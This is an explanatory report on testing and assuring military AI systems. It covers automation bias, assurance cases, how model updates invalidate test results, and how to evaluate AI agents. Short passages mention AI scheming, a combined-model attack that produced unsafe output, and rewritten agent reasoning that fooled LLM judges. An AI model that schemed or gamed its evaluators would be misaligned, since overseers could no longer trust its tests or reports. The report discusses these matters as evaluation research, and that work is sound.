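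Twenty-four errors are too few for a precise result, since the true share of wrong advice that analysts accept could be anywhere from about 55% to 88%. Testers therefore plant more errors by adding boxes to tankers, removing boxes from launchers and delaying some boxes until the vehicle has nearly left the picture. The planted errors should resemble ones the recogniser makes, because anyone would reject a box around an empty road. They should also be rare, or the analysts will become more suspicious than they would be in the field. The testers then repeat some trials with 10 seconds per vehicle, and some near the end of a shift.

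| Measure | How testers can obtain it |
|---|---|
| Joint accuracy | Count the team's right answers, and report missed launchers and false reports separately |
| Wrong advice accepted | Divide the AI errors that analysts let through by all the AI errors they saw |
| Right advice rejected | Divide the right answers that analysts overruled by all the right answers they saw |
| Time to intervene | Time each correction from the first visible sign of the error, and count those that came too late |
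| Workload | Use a questionnaire, eye tracking or a second task, such as answering radio calls |
| Understanding | Pause the video and ask what the recogniser will mark next |

*To Err Is AI!* (2024) counts only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. This is a fairer test of over-reliance, because an analyst who would have made the same mistake alone was not misled by the AI. The paper separates cases where the advice could correct a wrong answer from cases where it could lead the person to abandon a right one. Testers using this method must ask for an answer before showing the advice, which may make analysts more careful than usual, so it belongs in a separate session.

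### What experiments have found

The pattern in the drone example is common. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Teams beat that standard when the person was better than the AI, and fell short of it when the AI was better.

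In October 2026 the same researchers published a similar analysis of generative AI, covering 420 papers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report in *AutoAnalysis* that, on average, teams of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams scored 0.35 standard deviations below the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Results varied too much between experiments to predict how any one system will perform from the averages, but the averages are a good reason to test the AI alone as well.

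The largest experiment on a military task used civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice that the researchers attributed to an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

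People with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with some background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These figures are weaker evidence of over-reliance than they seem, because they include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one.

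Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison used only the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the civilians in 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, background in AI and other differences.

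This is evidence that results from the public may not apply to soldiers, but it does not establish that military training made the difference. The researchers surveyed the civilians three years before the cadets, and the cadets were much better at the task. The civilians got 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77%.

The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of trials (229 of 516). About half the trials contained correct advice, so cadets would have rejected nearly nine-tenths of it. The count probably includes trials in which cadets were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate cadets' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answer.

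Serving operators took part in DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments with AI planning tools. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that in the third experiment, in September 2025, people typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48% were viable. The AI tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's courses of action were viable. These figures compare people with the tools but do not measure how well they worked together. The organisers saw no hallucinations, so operators had little chance to show that they would catch one. The first DASH experiment did measure operators and software together, and AFCEA, an association for military communications, reports that teams decided seven times faster with the software.

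### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air defence system whose software classifies radar tracks and can fire automatically. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that US Patriot units made 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, of which nine succeeded against ballistic missiles and two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. The software followed programmed rules, but its operators had much the same task as people who supervise a learned model.

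The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait. The software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft did not answer the electronic request to identify itself. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that Patriot training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on identifying false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Over-reliance on the system was only part of the cause. The inquiry also blamed overly broad classification rules, a probable power fault in the Tornado's identification equipment and the battery's poor communications.

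After this accident, commanders kept launchers on standby so that people could check again before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this extra step failed. When radar interference produced a false missile track, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so one fired at once, and its missile hit a US Navy F-18. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the system would do this.

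Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach operator training. The Army later taught crews to question the system. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

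### Is a human in the loop a safeguard?

Helmer and colleagues argue that many AI systems rely on people to fix the machine's errors, but that testers do not effectively check whether people do so. Officials often say that a system is safe because a person approves its recommendations, but that approval may provide little protection. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms.

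A person at the screen could still be an effective safeguard, but a test of the drone would first have to show that:

- the analyst can see signs of the error, on the video or from another source such as radar
- nearly all corrections arrive before the unit acts on the report
- analysts catch a stated share of planted errors at a normal workload, including late in a shift
- the team makes fewer harmful errors than the recogniser alone.

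The team in the example fails the last condition, because it reported 14 harmless vehicles as launchers, while the recogniser alone reported 12. Testers would need to see analysts catch 22 independent false boxes in a row to show, with 90% confidence, that analysts catch at least 90% of them. To show with the same confidence that analysts catch at least 99%, testers would need to see 230 caught in a row.

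Programmes cannot replace joint testing by multiplying the separate error rates of the AI and the operator, because both may make the same mistakes. Suppose the recogniser wrongly marks 20 of 1,000 vehicles as launchers, and analysts working alone mistake 10% of harmless vehicles for launchers. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of two false detections that the analysts would accept. But if ten of the 20 are inflatable decoys that also fool the analysts, they will accept at least ten. An AI agent is even harder to supervise, since it may take many steps between checks.

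### Few users, low stakes and other objections

The most serious practical problem is finding enough users to test. An AI model can process thousands of cases, but Helmer and colleagues expect most systems to get tens of test participants at best, and they say nobody has a validated simulation of the human to replace them. Judgements by the same person also tend to be similar, as images from the same flight are. If the correlation between judgements by the same analyst is 0.2, the ten analysts' 200 judgements with the recogniser provide about as much information as 42 independent ones. Twenty analysts making ten judgements each would provide as much as about 71.

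Substitute participants are easier to find than real operators, but their results may not apply to those operators. *Eyes on the Mission* (2026) found that cues based on eye tracking improved decisions in a simulated drone command centre. A related study, *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026), cautions that its participants had military training but were not mission commanders.

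Artificial stakes are another problem. The West Point cadets received a small amount of course credit for a survey that took a median of 12 minutes. A Patriot general described the real job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hunter and colleagues propose "reliance drills", in which an organisation secretly plants AI errors during ordinary work, much as companies send staff fake scam emails. The drone unit could do this on training flights, with a supervisor ready to stop a false report. The risk would be too high during combat, and Hunter and colleagues would confine nuclear command drills to a training environment.

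Drills also change the people they test. Analysts who know that some boxes are fake may start to reject good ones, so testers should keep measuring both kinds of error and explain the results afterwards. Trust can also change without a drill. One lieutenant was sceptical of AI before the third DASH experiment but trusted it more after using the tools. The same unit might therefore under-use the AI when tested on the first day and over-rely on it when tested a month later.

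Units also differ. Kahn and colleagues want similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, other services and mid-career officers, who might be more or less prone to automation bias than cadets. Testers could try the drone with two ordinary units, one experienced with the system and one new to it, and report their results separately. If only the experienced unit catches enough false boxes, its result should not count as evidence for the new unit.

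## How does test evidence support a decision to field the system?

By the end of testing, the milestone decision authority has results from flights, simulations, attack tests and trials with analysts. The authority must then decide whether these results justify giving the drone to a unit that will fly it in a different place, against an enemy that was not part of the tests. An assurance case sets out the reasoning that connects the results to that decision.

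In Britain, new defence, nuclear and rail systems need a safety case, an assurance case about safety, before officials can approve them. The practice began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins.

### Claims, evidence and argument

A claim states what must be true for the system to be acceptable, the evidence is what testers have observed, and the argument explains why that evidence supports a claim about use in the field. Test results come from one version of the system, under particular conditions, at sampled points and with particular measures. The argument has to justify treating each of these as a match for real use. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument give only the appearance of assurance.

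A short case for the drone, with invented results, might have this top claim:

> Within the operating envelope, an ordinary Army unit using model version 4.2 will report at least 70% of the launchers its drone flies past and send at most one false report in eight hours of flying.

Three sub-claims support it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why the evidence should apply in the field |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser marks at least 80% of launchers and at most 3% of other objects within 10 seconds | It marked 88 of 100 launchers and 19 of 1,000 other objects | Testers flew the production drone at sites the developer had never used, half over desert and half over snow |
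| Analysts confirm at least 90% of correct boxes and send at most one false report in eight hours | In a two-week trial, they confirmed 188 of 200 correct boxes and sent five false reports in 80 hours of flying | The analysts had ordinary training, worked full shifts and got no help from the developer |
| The screen warns the analyst within 5 seconds when the drone leaves the limits it can measure | The warning appeared in time on all 60 crossings | The warning depends on conventional software that checks position, light and range |

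Together, the first two sub-claims imply that the unit reports at least 72% of launchers. The trial directly supports the limit on false reports. A unit that averaged one false report every eight hours would average ten in 80 hours, and would have only about a 7% chance of sending five or fewer.

One doubt remains because the testers filmed all 50 of the snow launchers at one range, during one clear week. They do not know whether the recogniser would do as well in fresh snow or on different ground, and they cannot find out by analysing the same footage further. The case therefore includes a restriction that a second analyst must search the whole video without the boxes when the system is used over snow, until testers have flown at another snowy site.

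### The 2025 claims-based framework

In the framework by Kapusta and colleagues, every military AI system has the same top claim, which is that within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without "unacceptable risks" throughout its life. Developers then write sub-claims for their own system and work through three phases.

1. To prepare for assurance, they describe the mission need, the system, its AI components and foreseeable misuse. They define the claims, decide what evidence each one needs and agree how reviewers will accept or reject the case.
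2. To establish assurance, they run an assessment, analyse the results, fix the problems and check that the fixes worked. They repeat this until the reviewers accept the case for the top claim.
3. To maintain assurance, they monitor the fielded system, collect feedback from operators, control versions, investigate incidents and reassess the system at intervals and after major changes.

The main artefacts are the claims, the assurance cases and an assurance plan, which records the activities, responsibilities, schedule and arrangements for the third phase. Developers can reuse documents from existing safety, cybersecurity and ethics reviews. For example, the drone's security authorisation would support a sub-claim about its radio link, but could no longer be taken as evidence about the whole system.

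The framework's term "unacceptable" links organisational risk management to the individual system. The organisation decides how much risk it will tolerate, and the developer must show with evidence that this drone stays within that limit.

The framework's weak point is its definition of success. A system counts as "assured" when the relevant stakeholders have enough confidence in the top claim and accept the case for it. Developers set the protocols for expressing that confidence, and the framework prescribes no roles for the review. A programme could therefore follow every step even if all its reviewers wanted the drone fielded. Kapusta and colleagues also say that using the framework in practice will require more detail on the steps.

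### AMLAS

The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), is narrower and more detailed, and concerns the safety of a machine-learning component, such as the recogniser. The first version appeared in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) applies the method's six stages to software that detects stop signs for a self-driving car.

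| Stage | What the team does | Stop-sign example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Works out what the component must do for the whole system to be safe | Detect a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres, with false detections in fewer than 1% of frames |
| Requirements | Translates this into measures for a model | Score at least 0.90 on mean average precision, including in rain, fog and glare |
| Data | Checks that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Remove German signs that British roads lack, and add synthetic images of heavy rain |
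| Learning | Trains candidate models, records the choices and selects one | Choose the best compromise between missed signs and false detections |
| Verification | Tests the model on difficult data that its developers have not used | Increase the fog until the model fails, and compare that level with the fog it will meet |
| Deployment | Checks the model on its real hardware and plans how to monitor it | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer |

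Each stage also has a template for part of the argument, which the team fills in with its own evidence. A reader can then trace a hazard that the organisation's safety engineers identified, such as a car that fails to stop, to a test result for one model.

The second stage of the example is the least convincing. Mean average precision combines recall, precision and the position of the boxes in one score. A detector could score 0.90 and still miss one sign in ten, although the first stage allows it to miss only 5% of frames. Paterson and colleagues require the team to show that the threshold meets the original safety requirements, but they list how to define precise metrics as an open question.

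Other teams have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, emergency braking for cars and hospital software. Clinical use of one system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed hazards that nobody had identified during design, so the team had to revisit its hazard analysis. The method has also informed guidance from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

AMLAS alone would not be enough for the drone. It concerns safety, so a complete AMLAS case might not show whether the unit finds more launchers. It also needs a wider case to cover the analyst, the radio link and the rest of the system. AMLAS was designed mainly for supervised learning, but *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error.

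### What the fielding authority can decide

An assurance case helps most when the authority can do more than say yes or no.

- Full approval suits a case with no doubt serious enough to restrict use. For the drone, testers would need similar results from several snowy sites.
- Approval within a narrower envelope suits a system with good evidence for only some conditions. The authority could approve the drone for desert alone, or allow flights over snow with the second analyst. If the unit cannot spare a second analyst, only the first option is realistic.
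- Staged fielding suits a system whose remaining doubts only real use can settle, provided that an early failure would do little harm. Porter and colleagues recommend it for systems that are too dangerous to test live but too difficult to simulate credibly. One unit might use the drone first, with another sensor confirming every report, and a second unit might follow after an agreed number of correct reports.
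- Refusal is right when the evidence contradicts the top claim, or when no workable restriction would prevent a serious harm. If analysts kept approving most false boxes even after retraining, the authority should refuse.

Operational need also counts, so a commander under missile attack may reasonably want to use the drone over snow immediately. A written case requires the authority to accept, openly and by name, the doubt about how it performs there. The approval should also state the conditions that would end it, since the model and the enemy's methods will change.

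### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. All 14 people on board died. A recent safety case had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts from the official inquiry in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The inquiry called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

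*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), by the lawyer who led the inquiry, describes how this happened. The writers of the safety case had not properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one. They had not involved the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base, few of whom knew that the case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

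Haddon-Cave also found that, in military safety cases generally, writers buried major hazards among trivial ones and auditors tended to check whether a team had followed the process without examining the substance. An auditor could make the same mistake with the drone by confirming that a hazard log exists and that someone has marked "snow" as closed, without asking where the testers filmed the snow.

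The Nimrod failure is good evidence that an assurance case can make people less careful, although the aircraft contained no learned model and the failure had several other causes, including old design flaws, budget cuts and poor maintenance. Haddon-Cave called such cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and his inquiry recommended making them shorter and renaming them "risk cases" to make clear that their purpose is to manage risk. Since no system is absolutely safe and most enter service with limitations, he wanted writers to show that "the risks are controlled" and to say where more work is needed.

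### Why testers should be independent

The developer profits from a pass and knows which conditions to avoid, so someone else has to choose the test and judge the result. The fielding authority should not do this either, because it is under pressure to deliver equipment and might treat a narrow miss as a pass.

*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) records that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, drew up the Nimrod safety case with the Ministry of Defence's project team, and that the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. An outside reviewer needs more than formal independence to be effective. The reviewer also needs access to the evidence, enough time and a reason to object.

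People who are independent of a system can also know less about it. Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write safety cases themselves, with a major role for front-line operators and maintainers. Analysts and mechanics might be the first to mention that the drone's lens ices over. They could sensibly help write the safety case, while a separate test agency tries to refute it.

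### Bias and the problem of scoring

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that assurance cases encourage confirmation bias, because writers look for evidence that supports a conclusion they have already reached. For example, a team that has to show the drone works in snow will naturally look for flights on which it did. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that this criticism echoes the Nimrod findings, and Habli and colleagues consider it credible.

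One remedy is to have reviewers build a counter-case, the best argument that the top claim is false. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes reviewers who did this for a safety case that an AI model could not scheme, meaning secretly pursue aims its developers did not intend. They found that the top claim was under-specified and that the argument had a gap, because the tests observed behaviour in specific tasks while the claim was about the absence of dangerous internal capabilities. The result is promising, but it shows only that the technique exposes weaknesses, and the developer still has to act on them.

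There is also no agreed way to score confidence in a whole assurance case. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviewed methods for calculating such a score and showed that they can give implausible results. Proponents had usually supported their methods with an example that produced a plausible answer instead of an experiment.

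Suppose assessors in the drone case are 90% sure of each of the three sub-claims. If the sub-claims are independent, multiplying gives 73% for all three. A more cautious method adds up the three 10% doubts and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives 70%. Now suppose the assessors divide the case into 50 smaller sub-claims and are 99% sure of each. The two methods then give 61% and 50%, so a more detailed case can look worse than a vague one.

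Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend these two calculations, which they had proposed earlier, for general use. Their new method depends on how the sub-claims relate to each other. For instance, two different kinds of test that address the same concern can raise confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the new method avoids the implausible results that Graydon and Holloway found.

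The new method improves the arithmetic, but assessors must still supply the starting probabilities, which are partly matters of opinion. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and use the score only after reviewers have checked the logic and looked for "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong. Reviewers must refute each defeater or show that the remaining risk is negligible. That order seems right for the drone too, because the authority would learn less from a score of 73% than from the fact that all the snow footage came from one range.

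### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

Habli and colleagues call the evidence base for the value of safety cases "poor". Two of the three, Habli and Hawkins, helped develop AMLAS, so they had little reason to exaggerate the problem. The main study they found relied on earlier literature and interviews with practitioners, and they describe reports from big projects as little more than detailed anecdotes. Paterson and colleagues were still evaluating AMLAS in 2025 through case studies, which show whether a team can use the method but not whether it prevents accidents.

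Accidents are a poor measure of whether safety cases work. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) points out that safety cases are most common in industries where disasters are severe but rare, so researchers can seldom collect enough data to isolate their effect. Habli and colleagues add that most other safety methods also lack evidence of their effect. They would rather ask whether safety cases work better than alternatives, such as detailed standards that prescribe what engineers must do.

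Wilkinson, in a reply to Leveson on the US Chemical Safety Board's website, argues that safety cases make companies take much more responsibility for managing their risks. That is plausible, but the Nimrod's project team paid someone else to do much of the thinking behind its safety case.

The best reason to write an assurance case is that it lets other people find the weak point in the argument for fielding the drone. An authority who fields it has to assume that the test results apply elsewhere, whether or not anyone writes the argument down. Researchers could test whether assurance cases help in practice by giving officials the same results for an imaginary drone, either as separate test reports or as an assurance case, and counting how many in each group notice that all the snow footage came from one range.

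## Does the evidence still hold when the system changes or is an AI agent?

An authority that approves the drone because model version 4.2 passed its tests assumes that the system in the field is the one the testers examined. That assumption can hold for years for a rifle, but developers change learned systems far more often. Even when the software stays the same, test results can go out of date because the enemy and the surroundings change.

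### What puts test results out of date

| Change | Results that may no longer hold | A suitable retest for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| The developer retrains the model | All results for the model, since it may now get wrong what it used to get right | Run both versions on stored footage, then film new sightings |
| Engineers compress the model for a new processor | Recall near the threshold, and the 10-second delay | Compare the versions on stored frames, and time the new one on the drone |
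| The Army fits a new camera | Recall and false alarms, since colour, sharpness and noise differ | Film new sightings with the new camera |
| The enemy changes its nets or decoys | Results for hidden launchers and for decoys | Stage sightings with copies of the new equipment |
| The unit gets a new mission | Results for conditions that differ, and perhaps the thresholds | Redraw the operating envelope and test the new part |

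The last two changes don't alter the drone itself. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Aircrews later worked out how to hit moving vehicles with it. People often adapt equipment like this in war, but when a system operates without a person in continuous control, testers have to find out whether it works for the new use.

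Some systems also keep learning in the field. The department says these are not yet widespread, and warns that test results for them are only a "snapshot". Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces, which could also keep it off passable brown ground. Over time, such a system may lose nearly everything it learned in its original training. The drone's recogniser changes only when the developer releases a new version, so testers know when to check it again.

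### One update to the recogniser

Suppose the enemy starts hiding launchers under a new type of net, and version 4.2 marks only 15 of 50. The developer retrains the model on images of the new nets, all filmed over desert, and delivers version 4.3.

The testers start with a regression test, which checks whether an update has broken anything that used to work. They run the old and updated versions on the stored footage from the original test, and then on new footage of the nets.

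| | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers marked over desert | 44 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Launchers marked over snow | 44 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| All launchers in the original test | 88 of 100 | 86 of 100 |
| Other objects marked | 19 of 1,000 | 21 of 1,000 |
| Launchers under the new nets | 15 of 50 | 43 of 50 |

Version 4.3 passes the original test, which required finding at least 86 launchers and flagging at most 22 other objects. But its recall over snow has dropped from 88% to 72%. The testers ran both versions on the same footage, so they can compare them launcher by launcher. Over snow, version 4.3 missed nine launchers that version 4.2 had found, and found one that version 4.2 had missed. If the versions were equally good over snow, a result at least this bad for version 4.3 would occur about 1% of the time.

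The Army could roll every drone back to version 4.2 if it has kept a working copy. That would restore the performance over snow, but also the weakness against the new nets. The Army would probably do better to use version 4.3 over desert and version 4.2 over snow until the developer has retrained the model on both kinds of image. Testers would then need some new footage, as well as the stored set, to test version 4.4.

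### Drift, triggers and expiry dates

The enemy may start using new nets without the unit knowing, so the unit needs a way to notice that the recogniser's performance has dropped. Engineers call a gradual change of this kind drift. The easiest ways to detect it are to compare live images with the test images or to track how many boxes the recogniser draws per hour. Neither method needs anyone to identify the vehicles, but a fall in the number of boxes may only mean that the launchers have left.

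A check against the truth is more informative. Suppose the unit also finds launchers by radar and checks whether the recogniser marked them. It could retest the recogniser whenever it misses six or more in a batch of 20 launchers. If recall is still 88%, about 3% of batches will cause a false alarm. If recall has fallen to 60%, each batch has an 87% chance of triggering a retest. If it has fallen only to 75%, the chance is 38%, so several batches might pass before anyone noticed.

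A unit that finds 20 launchers a year by radar could not use this rule. It would do better with an expiry date, after which the approval lapses unless testers renew the evidence. Different evidence can have different dates. If the enemy produces a new decoy every three months, results for decoys might expire just as often, while results for the warning at the edge of the operating envelope could last until someone changes the software or sensors behind it. An expiry date is crude, but it works even when nobody has noticed a problem.

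The department recommends continuous monitoring, regular realistic tests and red-team attacks for systems already in the field. It concedes that this requires staff, may disrupt operations and creates data security problems. MITRE's *DTE&A Systems Engineering Processes to Test AI Right* (2023) adds the evaluation card, which records how testers examined a model and what they found. Testers would update the card for as long as the model is in service, so whoever receives version 4.3 could see that all the snow footage came from one range.

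All this takes time, and there is pressure to go faster. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's former Joint AI Center, expects wartime updates "in hours and days, not months and years" and warns that a model will go stale if it isn't updated. He suggests training people in combat units to test updates themselves, and perhaps giving them a special badge.

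A unit could do the regression test itself, since a trained sergeant with a laptop could run stored footage overnight. It is less suited to making the decision that follows, because a tester whose own commander wants the update by morning is not independent. The central test agency could choose the footage and set the pass marks beforehand, so that the unit only runs the test.

Moving a model between services is also a change. Courtney gives the example of an Air Force model for predicting aircraft engine faults, which the Navy wants to adapt for ships' turbines. The Navy's testers would start again and would not even have to read the Air Force's assurance case. They would be right to test the model on turbines, but ignoring evidence about the unchanged parts would be wasteful.

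### Why agents are harder to keep up with

These methods are harder to apply to a language model because its supplier often decides when to replace it and because the same question can produce different answers. An AI agent built on such a model may also keep a memory, which can change its behaviour while the version number stays the same. If the rules require retesting only after a declared update, this change won't trigger a retest.

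Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that maintains a picture of the ships and aircraft around a naval task group. When one officer relieves another, the system passes on its observations and inferences without distinguishing between them, so the new officer cannot tell how far to trust the picture. Nobody has changed the software, so the records still describe it as the certified system. Clearing the memory would restore the system that testers examined, but would also remove the continuity between watches that made it useful.

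### The review of testing methods

Their review, published in August 2026, is the most thorough public examination of whether existing military test methods work for agents. They screened 26 documents, mainly from US, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 distinct testing practices. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. For each practice, they asked what it assumes about the system under test and whether an agent's properties would undermine that assumption. They identified eight assumptions in four groups.

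| Group | What testers assume | How an agent could break the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behaviour into classes and test an example of each | It proposes two similar troop movements, one routine and one that leaves the main force unprotected |
| Specifiability | They can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to search |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems are known before fielding | An ally's system joins the network later |
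| Stability | Repeated trials are independent results from one stable process | A small early difference sends later steps in another direction |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Its memory grows with every watch |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | It reorders priorities, perhaps because of new intelligence or because it misread the order |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Its subagents produce sound supply and strike plans that assume different timetables |
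| Supervisability | A person understands the system and has time to stop it | It makes recommendations faster than an officer can check them |

They then worked out ten claims that an assurance case for an agent might make, and looked for methods that could support each one. The claims cover only the first three groups, because evidence on supervision would need studies of human users, which were outside the scope of the review.

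| Claim | A method that could support it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is trustworthy in one defined role and context | Scenarios sampled from a declared envelope, as for self-driving cars | War is harder to describe in advance than roads |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks acceptable | Review of each step | Labelling every step is slow and costly |
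| A program checks dangerous actions against rules before the agent carries them out | Formal rules on which tools the agent may use | A mission goal in ordinary language is too vague to check this way |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Many runs from the same starting point | A good average can hide tasks with very unstable results |
| They can trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays and altered memories | Logs alone do not establish the cause |
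| A correction reaches everything that depends on the wrong information in time | Records of what each memory was derived from | Harm can occur before every copy is corrected |
| Evidence about single agents also holds, or is re-established, for the group | Tests and attacks on the whole group | No public standard protocol |
| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | The methods are still new |
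| They can trace a failure through the group | Faults planted where one agent hands over to another | Checks at handovers miss well-formed but false content |
| They can detect new capabilities or goals that arise in the group | Monitoring of how the agents coordinate | Nobody has validated the alarm limits |

In one cited experiment, an attacker who combined two models got unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. A cited review found that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the normal variation between runs, so the apparent improvements could have been due to chance.

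Automated judging can also be unreliable. Step-by-step review is slow, so developers often use a second language model to do it. Researchers found that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions could raise such a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would use these judges to explore and sort results, but not to certify a system.

They conclude that the public record does not support broad claims about how a whole agentic system will behave. Four narrower kinds of claim could be supportable if the methods mature: that the agent stays reliable within a bounded mission, that testers can judge its steps as well as its answers, that a program enforces certain limits, and that its variation between runs is known. Some of the evidence could come only from use, so the fielding decision would stay under review. The approval would state the conditions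 that end it and name who is responsible for each remaining doubt.

The review has clear limits, most of which it acknowledges. It did no empirical testing, but inferred from descriptions of agents and methods that the methods would not suit the agents. It had access only to public documents, so classified programmes may have solved some of the problems, and formal guidance may omit what experienced testers do in practice. It found its interviewees through personal contacts. Many of the proposed remedies come from civilian research that nobody has tried in a military headquarters. The review is therefore good evidence that the published methods have gaps, but it does not establish how often an agent would fail because of them.

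### From a single output to a sequence of actions

Testers can judge the recogniser one box at a time. An agent, by contrast, might have to find a missile battery by searching satellite images and radar records, and then draft a report. In one run, it checks both sources and reports the right location. In another, it skips the radar records, guesses, and happens to report the same location. A test that scored only the report would pass both runs, although guessing will eventually send a strike to the wrong place. Testers therefore need to assess the whole sequence of searches, choices and messages, which researchers call a trajectory.

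Long sequences also magnify small error rates. If a task has 50 steps, each succeeds 99% of the time, the errors are independent and the agent cannot recover from any of them, the chance of completing the task is:

0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605, or about 60%

To reach 95%, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

Correlated errors change the result. Suppose the agent makes no errors on 90% of missions but fails 10% of steps on the rest, perhaps because someone has planted false records. The average step still succeeds 99% of the time, but the agent now completes about 90% of its missions. This pattern of errors is better on average but more dangerous in war, because an enemy could create the bad conditions on purpose. Running the agent again would not help, since the second attempt would rely on the same false records.

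An agent also completes more tasks if it can recover from its errors. If errors are again independent but the agent notices and fixes 80% of them, only 0.2% of steps remain wrong, and it completes about 90% of its tasks. But if it also changes 0.5% of its correct steps into wrong ones, its completion rate drops to about 71%. An analyst can similarly lose the benefit of catching errors by overruling good advice. Recovery is also limited because an agent cannot take back a message that another unit has already acted on.

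Testers cannot tell from the 99% figure alone which of these cases applies. They have to run the whole task many times.

### How much do agents vary from run to run?

*AgentLens* (2026) gives the clearest example of a stable average hiding unstable results. It ran the same coding agent five times on 32 test scenarios. The overall quality score hardly changed between runs, with a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.9, but 16 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. Of the rest, 15 passed every time and one failed every time. The researchers deliberately chose a mid-range model they expected to be inconsistent, so stronger agents may do better.

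*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (October 2026) found large differences in how consistently models performed. When researchers repeated 50 tasks, results varied on 18% of tasks for GPT-Sol, the most consistent model, and on 46% for Sonnet, the least consistent. On a set of 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. A supplier who ran each task five times and counted any success would report a 28% success rate, while a commander who needed the agent to work every time would get 14%.

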